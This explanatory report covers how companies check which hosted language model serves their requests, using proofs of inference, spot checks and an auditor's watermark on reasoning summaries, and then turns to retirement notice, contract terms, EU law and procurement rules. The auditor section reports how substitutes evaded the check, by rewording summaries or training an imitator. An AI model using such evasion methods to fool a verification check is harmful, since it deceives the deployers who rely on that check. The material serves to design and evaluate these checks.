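A proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. The deployer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and checking takes far less computation than running the model.

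Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and a simple example shows how a check can be cheaper than the calculation. Suppose a provider reports that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = C = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the deployer picks a random column of numbers, r = (1, 2), and checks that A × (B × r) equals C × r. Both come to (63, 143). If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, C × r would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For large tables this takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B. Modern proof systems build on related ideas and also cover the rest of the model.

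In 2024, the system zkLLM took 986 seconds to produce a commitment for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves answers from Qwen2.5-32B. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic tried on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The table draws mainly on Solberg's comparison of the two, but takes FlashProve's overhead from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

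| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | 44 | 111 |
| Cost relative to running the model | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Output covered by default | The whole reply, including random sampling | One token at temperature zero |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
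| Top token differs from the original model's | 13.7% of positions | 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text |

The speeds include prompt tokens. FlashProve processes tokens in segments of 1,024, so by default it uses about nine seconds of GPU time for each output token it checks. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard.

FlashProve's proofs are *zero-knowledge*, which means they reveal nothing about the weights. Sable's proofs are not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore suited to open-weight models.

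Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding depends on the order of operations. The provider would have to serve this version to customers, and it differs slightly from the original, as the last row of the table shows. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's version scored within 1.6 points of the original on the exam MMLU and within 1.7 on school mathematics, so a deployer with a 1-point margin would have to test it like any other replacement. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from unmodified services, but one proof for a model about 50 times smaller than Sable's took 450 seconds of GPU time.

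A proof of 4,096 tokens with Sable costs about 6.4 cents, so proving every answer would be expensive for a service like Verint's. Spot checks are much cheaper. Suppose a provider sends 0.8 percent of requests to a substitute model, the share that Anthropic's routers initially misdirected in 2025. If the deployer demands proofs for 375 randomly chosen answers, which would cost about $24, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one answer came from the substitute. The provider can't produce a valid proof for that answer. The check works only if the provider doesn't know which answers the deployer will choose until it has sent them all.

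*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that spot-checks the computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals those along one path through the network. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The deployer receives about 3.4 MB of data, including some of the weights, and could miss a change that didn't affect the chosen path.

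### An auditor for closed models

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a check for closed models that relies on a trusted auditor. The check uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer.

Before the service opens, the provider gives the auditor access to each model. The auditor secretly assigns each one a list of about 30 percent of the tokens in its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries favor those tokens. The provider uses the add-on to write summaries but never sees the list. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the name of the claimed model. It counts the listed tokens, C, and calculates

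Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine summaries contain 60 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 40 scores −4 and fails.

The researchers tested seven substitutions among four small open-weight models. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the check detected an average of 99.9 percent of substitutions on mathematics, 100 percent on programming and 97.5 percent on general questions. It detected eight-bit copies of three models at least 91 percent of the time, but detected those of the smallest model between 4 and 45 percent of the time. Rewording the summaries reduced average detection on mathematics to 79 percent. When the researchers trained a substitute to imitate genuine summaries, the check accepted up to 63 percent of the imitations.

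A provider could also write the summary with the genuine model and the answer with a cheaper one. The researchers acknowledge that their check provides no evidence about the answer unless something else links the answer to the summary.

### What deployers can get now

Deployers of open-weight models have the most choice. They can replay answers at temperature zero with any host that allows that setting, and Karvonen and colleagues have released software that works with vLLM. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support attestation, so a deployer can look for a host that offers it or rent the chips directly. Sable and FlashProve are open source, but FlashProve is a prototype and neither is a commercial service. noze reports the launch of Attestable, a product for zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

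A company that buys a closed model from its developer usually gets model names and change logs, and sometimes logprobs. It can't replay answers or check activation records, because both require the weights. In June 2025, Anthropic described a system that releases keys only to machines with the expected software, but called it an early sketch. FlashProve could in principle prove which version of Claude wrote an answer without revealing the weights, but Anthropic demonstrated it on Llama. For now, a company that wants attestation, proofs or an outside auditor for a closed model has to persuade the provider to supply them.

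## What contracts and procurement rules give the deployer

A deployer that wants more evidence than its provider volunteers needs a contract that requires the provider to supply it. Most deployers accept standard terms, which let the provider change or retire a model and leave the customer to check the answers. The services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether answers are accurate and suit its purpose. Anthropic's terms for schools and an older set for Amazon Bedrock customers impose a similar duty.

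### How long a pinned model lasts

Providers publish their retirement rules on documentation pages. The table below draws on the pages of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud (Google Cloud's from early 2026), and on Kim's summary of Anthropic's policy. The Amazon row comes from AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026.

| Provider | Notice for a standard model | On the retirement date | Other conditions |
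|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | Requests fail | Shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail | Publishes "not sooner than" dates for active models |
| Google Cloud | Usually a date set at release | Requests fail | Blocks new access a month earlier |
| Microsoft | A date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and a notice at least 60 days before | Some deployments upgrade automatically, the rest fail | Grants no extensions |
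| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail | Existing customers may lose access after 15 idle days |

Microsoft makes the strongest promise about what a pinned version means. It says that once a model is generally available, its weights and API are "fixed", and security patches to the software around it "don't affect outputs". Anthropic promises only that the weights stay fixed. Microsoft's promise is unlikely to hold for every token, because a different batch size can change an answer. A deployer could still cite it in a complaint if monitoring showed a lasting shift in outputs.

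Customers do not always get the notice period that a provider publishes. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets a six-month minimum, and neither model is a preview or one of the specialized variants for which OpenAI promises only three months. An older version of the page already contained the six-month minimum. OpenAI may have relied on its exception for safety and compliance, but its table of shutdowns lists no reason. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer titled a complaint "without required notice".

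Providers can also retire the same snapshot on different dates. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard regional service on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. AWS warns that only the dates on its own model cards apply to Bedrock. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's schedule on Bedrock, including the right to shorten notice for safety reasons.

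Google has tended to postpone retirement dates. It had planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026, but Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* announced a delay to 16 October. In September, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced a five-month extension for an image model. An extension helps a deployer that is running late, but not one that has already rushed its tests to meet the original date.

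The same word can mean different things across providers, and even within one. At OpenAI, a "deprecated" model still works, and Microsoft's documentation uses the word the same way. In Microsoft's API, however, the status "Deprecated" means the model has stopped working. Google Cloud normally calls a version "stable" if it is ready for products. But in one of its question-answering services, "stable" is an alias for a model that changes periodically, according to Google Cloud's *Answer generation model versions and lifecycle for the Answer API (Legacy)*. A contract is safer if it gives exact model identifiers and dates.

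### How much of the notice is usable

A deployer can compare two models only while both are available, so the time it has for testing is

test time = retirement date − the later of (notice date, date the replacement becomes available)

A Microsoft customer knows a model's retirement date 18 months ahead but gets the official replacement only about 90 days before that date. Customers with provisioned deployments, which reserve capacity in advance, get the replacement in their own region about 30 days before retirement. Microsoft says AI is improving so fast that a replacement chosen earlier might no longer be the best one by the time customers have to move. A deployer can test other models sooner but may then have to repeat the work on the model Microsoft picks.

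On standard deployments, Microsoft can also make the switch itself. The customer chooses one of three settings:

- upgrade as soon as Microsoft names a new default version;
- upgrade only when the current version retires;
- never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement.

With either of the first two settings, a model that the deployer has never tested could start answering its customers. The third causes an outage if the deployer misses the date, but an outage is easy to notice. A company whose product gives medical information might therefore prefer the third setting, while a company that sorts routine emails might prefer to stay online.

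The upgrade can happen before customers can try the new model on the same type of deployment. Before Microsoft moved two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in March 2026, GPT-5.1 had not been available as a standard regional deployment anywhere. The upgrade introduced it in eight regions. A customer could have tested it earlier on Microsoft's global service, but that would not have shown whether the regional servers behaved the same way.

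AWS never migrates customers automatically, but under its inactivity rule, a company that stops using an old model may lose access to it even if the retirement date is months away. A company that moves all its traffic to a new model and finds a serious fault three weeks later may therefore be unable to go back. Sending the old model a few requests each week should prevent this. The 45-day notice that applies to some models would also be too short for a team that needs seven weeks for testing.

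Notice of a model's retirement has to reach someone who can act on it. Kim found that several projects learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail. Kim points out that an email to the account's creator is useless if that person was a contractor who has left, and suggests that providers put a warning in API responses. OpenAI now lets a program look up a model's shutdown date, so a deployer could check it every day.

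### What a customer can do about a worse model

OpenAI's agreement allows it to update its services, but lets customers leave if an update "materially reduces" functionality. OpenAI will notify the customer of such an update by email. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records the same right in the version dated 1 January 2026. A copy of the agreement that OpenAI offers to US government buyers through the reseller Carahsoft contains it too.

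This protection is weaker than it looks. The right to leave begins when OpenAI gives notice, so a customer that discovers an unannounced change would first have to argue that OpenAI should have given notice. A drop in accuracy on refund questions may not count as reduced functionality, because the model can still do everything its documentation lists. Five business days is also too short for most deployers to run a careful test.

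Leaving can be expensive as well. Unless the customer terminates "for cause", any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment becomes due as soon as the agreement ends. On a literal reading, this applies to a customer that leaves because of an update. A company that had committed to spend $500,000 and had spent $200,000 could owe the other $300,000 immediately.

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". A customer could argue that 92 days' notice breaches this warranty, because OpenAI promises six months in the documentation. The argument depends on the agreement's definition of "Documentation" and on whether the safety exception applied. Beyond this warranty, OpenAI provides the service "as is". It doesn't promise that answers will be accurate, that the service will meet the customer's requirements, or that OpenAI will correct defects.

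With a few exceptions, such as gross negligence, even a deployer that wins a claim can't recover lost profits, and OpenAI's liability can't exceed what the deployer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a deployer pays $10,000 a month and a change in the model causes 5,000 extra wrong answers a month, each costing $5. Even if the whole loss of $25,000 a month were recoverable, it would pass the $120,000 limit in less than five months.

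Customers who use preview models have even less protection. Google Cloud can change or withdraw them without notice, offers no warranty, and limits its liability to $25,000 or the agreement's normal limit, whichever is lower. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, also exclude any warranty for beta services. OpenAI's terms override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, so a deployer that negotiates a clause about model changes should state that the clause takes priority over the service terms.

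In a *service-level agreement* (SLA), a provider promises a standard of service and usually gives the customer credits if it misses that standard. The standard SLAs for hosted models cover availability and, for some reserved capacity, speed. Amazon's SLA for Bedrock, for instance, is based on the share of requests that fail, so a wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success. An uptime measure would not have detected Anthropic's August 2025 routing fault as long as the misdirected requests got answers. A customer who buys Google's services through a reseller can claim credits only from the reseller.

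### Limits on testing and publishing

Google Cloud's terms allow customers to run benchmark tests but not to "permit a third party to" run them. Read literally, this prevents a deployer from hiring an outside auditor to benchmark the service. The terms don't specify whether a private acceptance test counts as a benchmark, so a deployer that wants an independent test should get written permission.

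A customer that publishes the results must also include everything needed to repeat the test, and must let Google test the customer's public products and publish those results. The first requirement makes published claims easier to check, but it would also force a deployer to reveal its test questions, which would make them less useful for later tests.

OpenAI's agreement has no clause about benchmarks, but several of its general restrictions could affect testing. Customers may not reverse engineer the service, bypass its safety measures, or extract data except in ways the agreement permits. Ordinary comparisons of answers should be allowed, but it is less clear whether a company may use jailbreaks to test whether a replacement is easier to misuse. The agreement also forbids either side to make public statements about their relationship without permission, so a company may need permission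 to name its supplier in a published report.

The version of Anthropic's commercial terms that ConductAtlas quotes has a similar ban on reverse engineering or duplicating the service, and on helping someone else do so. None of these terms clearly prohibits fingerprinting, which doesn't recover the model's weights or code.

A deployer that is about to lose a model may want to save the model's answers and train a cheaper open-weight model to imitate them. The vendor's terms may restrict this. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, with certain exceptions. Keeping old answers as a reference for tests is much less likely to break such a rule than training on them.

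### What EU law makes providers disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies that build on general-purpose models a right to some information. The Act defines a "deployer" as an organization that uses an AI system. A company that builds its own product on a hosted model will often be a "provider" of an AI system under the Act, and the documentation rules are meant for such companies.

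Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to prepare documentation for them, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider can still protect its trade secrets. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use;
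- its release date, licence and methods of distribution;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to build it into a product;
- where applicable, information about the data used to train and test it.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

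Annex XII would help a deployer shortlist replacements, and the duty to update the documentation means a new version should not keep an old description. But the annex's list does not include advance notice of changes or retirement, test results for the deployer's own task, or a way to confirm which weights are running.

Providers that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release. They also agree to answer requests for further information that a company needs to understand the model or meet its legal duties, normally within 14 days. A deployer could use such a request to ask how a successor's capabilities differ from those of its current model.

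A company that modifies a model can become legally responsible for the model itself. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that. If the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴.

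A company can acquire duties much more easily through how it uses a model. If it adapts a general-purpose system to a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Replacing the model inside such a system may also be a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment, unless the original assessment already covered the change. A company that expects its model to be retired in a year or two therefore has good reason to describe the replacement procedure in the original assessment.

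The EU's Data Act also helps customers switch between cloud services. For customers with a billing address in the European Economic Area, Google Cloud's terms allow 14 days for intake, 30 days to begin the move and another 30 to complete it, followed by at least 30 days to recover data. Google has to give reasonable help and keep the service running. The customer can take its data and settings but not Gemini, because the law does not require Google to hand over its own protected technology.

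### Public purchasers

Public bodies can set requirements for AI suppliers in a tender. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in 2025, provide ready-made text, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover areas such as documentation, risk management, human oversight and audits. They are voluntary, and they aren't a complete contract because they leave out acceptance, payment, delivery times and liability. A city that used them would still have to write its own acceptance test and remedy for a model that got worse.

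Memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (April 2025) sets rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. It directs them to guard against dependence on one vendor through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. It also calls for terms that let agencies monitor a system's performance and that require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. A December 2025 memorandum on political neutrality in language models directs agencies to request documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from vendors. These documents help an agency choose a model, but they are not evidence that a replacement does the agency's work as well as the old model did.

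A vendor may not offer the good terms that an agency is instructed to seek. Microsoft's government clouds usually support only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. That gives an agency about a third of the testing time that commercial customers get on Microsoft's global service, although the agency's security reviews may well take longer.

Portability is also of limited use if it covers only the data. A closed model's weights stay with the provider, so an agency that leaves can take only its prompts, records, graded answers and test programs. It can lose even those if it keeps them on the provider's platform. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its evaluation service and its system for storing reusable prompts on 30 November. It told customers to move their prompts into their own code and their tests to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

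Fine-tuned models are even harder to move. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027. Two public bodies with the same fine-tuned model could have deadlines nine months apart because they bought it from different companies.

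### Medical devices and banks

Regulators in some fields expect companies to plan for changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device with AI software submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance on these plans, which it finalized in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
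2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the standards that each change has to meet;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. This resembles an acceptance test whose margin and method the regulator approved in advance.

A hosted language model fits this arrangement badly. The maker can plan a move from one pinned snapshot to another and specify the tests the new one must pass, but it can't plan a change that the provider makes without telling it. Zhou makes the same point about regulated software in general, noting that a provider's update can alter how a product behaves even if the product's own code stays the same, and that a large enough shift may require a new assessment or a report to the regulator. A device maker therefore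 needs the provider's promise of a fixed version more than most deployers do, unless it has weights it can run itself.

US bank regulators rely more on the bank's own judgment. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of using models. It told banks to validate models they buy from vendors as well as models they build, even when the vendor keeps the details secret. It also told them to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. Users of hosted language models now lose access to a model every year or two.

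The regulators' 2023 joint guidance on third parties lists subjects for a bank to consider in a contract, including performance measures, the right to audit, notice of significant changes, and enough time for an orderly move to another supplier. Under the guidance, a bank that lacks the bargaining power to get the terms it wants should understand what it is missing and decide whether it can still accept the risk. A small bank that can't get a longer notice period from an AI company could, for example, keep a second model tested and ready.

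The FDA can refuse to authorize a device, so its requirements shape the product before anyone sells it. The bank guidance doesn't have the force of law and sets no accuracy threshold or number of days. A bank therefore has more freedom to change models quickly, but it has to defend its choice when an examiner asks.

### Clauses that a deployer can measure

A clause such as "the provider will maintain the quality of the model" is hard to enforce because the two sides can disagree about what quality means. The clauses below rely on dates, records and test results instead. The numbers are examples.

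| Clause | What it could require | How the deployer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifier | One name refers to one set of weights at one precision, and the provider logs every change to the system around it | Returned model names, regular monitoring, attestation where available |
| Notice | 180 days, by email to two named contacts | The date of the email |
| Overlap | Both models available for 90 days, in the region and type of deployment the customer uses | The customer's own request logs |
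| Right to test | The customer and its auditor may run tests and publish scores without publishing the questions | Whether the provider blocks or objects to the tests |
| Acceptance test | Agreed cases, graders, sample size and margin | The test results |
| Remedy | A fee credit, longer access to the old model, or exit without paying the rest of a minimum commitment | Invoices and access logs |

Notice and overlap are the easiest of these to enforce because checking them only requires counting days. The fixed identifier is the hardest because, although black-box tests can show that an endpoint's behavior has changed, the provider could attribute the change to new hardware. The clause therefore works better if it also requires the provider to explain, within a set number of days, any change that an agreed monitoring test detects.

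An acceptance clause has to specify who must prove what, because "a test at the 5 percent level" could require the deployer to show a loss or the provider to show that any loss is small. In the earlier example of 1,000 paired cases, only the old model was right on 60 and only the new model was right on 50. If the contract compensates the deployer only for a statistically significant loss, the deployer gets nothing. If the provider has to show that the loss is smaller than 2 points, the deployer can claim its remedy, because the same results can't rule out a loss of 2.7 points.

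The provider also needs protection from bad luck. Suppose the contract pays a credit whenever a monthly test shows a significant loss, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the model never changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one undeserved credit in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

If the contract requires two failures in a row, the chance falls below 3 percent. But the deployer then has to tolerate a real fault for at least another month, unless the contract lets it repeat a failed test immediately on new cases.

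A credit works best as a remedy if the contract fixes the amount in advance, because the deployer then doesn't have to prove what each wrong answer cost. Many deployers would value longer access to the old model more than money. Microsoft refuses all such extensions, while OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For models on Bedrock, AWS mentions private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer.

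### Why providers refuse some of these terms

Safety is the best reason for a provider to resist a long notice period. If a model turns out to help people make weapons, or an attacker finds a reliable way around its safeguards, the provider shouldn't have to wait 180 days to act. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to act faster in such cases. A contract can allow urgent changes and still require the provider to report them within a day, give a general reason, and let the customer leave without a penalty. It could also require the provider to record which exception it used, so that it doesn't use safety as an excuse to avoid ordinary notice.

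Old models also occupy scarce hardware. Microsoft says its regional services get new models last, "as older models retire and capacity is reallocated". A provider that kept an old model on eight chips costing $3 an hour each would pay about $210,000 a year, however few requests arrived. Covering that would take $21,000 from each of ten remaining customers, or the full amount from a single one. Serving the model in several regions multiplies the cost.

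Providers can charge extra for continued access to an old model. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the policy for older Bedrock models, gives customers at least six months between the notice and the shutdown. For models that retire after 1 February 2026, the model's developer can set a higher price for the later part of this period, which lasts at least three months. This seems a reasonable compromise if the contract states the price, since otherwise the developer could make the old model too expensive to keep.

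Some of the reasons providers give for retiring models are about convenience. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 email that a customer posted on the company's forum, OpenAI said it was retiring a group of older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". A shorter list is easier to maintain and helps new customers choose, but it does little for a deployer that has long since built a product around its model. Kim argues that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice, since few projects leave a provider that retires their model. The same finding suggests that providers lose little by keeping notice short, so a single deployer may not get better terms unless it spends a lot or can credibly threaten to leave.

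Providers have the strongest case against guaranteeing accuracy on a deployer's own task. The deployer writes the prompt, selects the documents and decides which requests to send, and any of these can lower the score without a change to the model. A provider is more likely to accept a test in which only the model changes and the prompts, documents and settings stay the same. Even then, it may agree only to let the deployer end the contract if the replacement fails. For a deployer with a large minimum commitment, that could be worth more than a promise of quality whose breach it would have to prove in arbitration.
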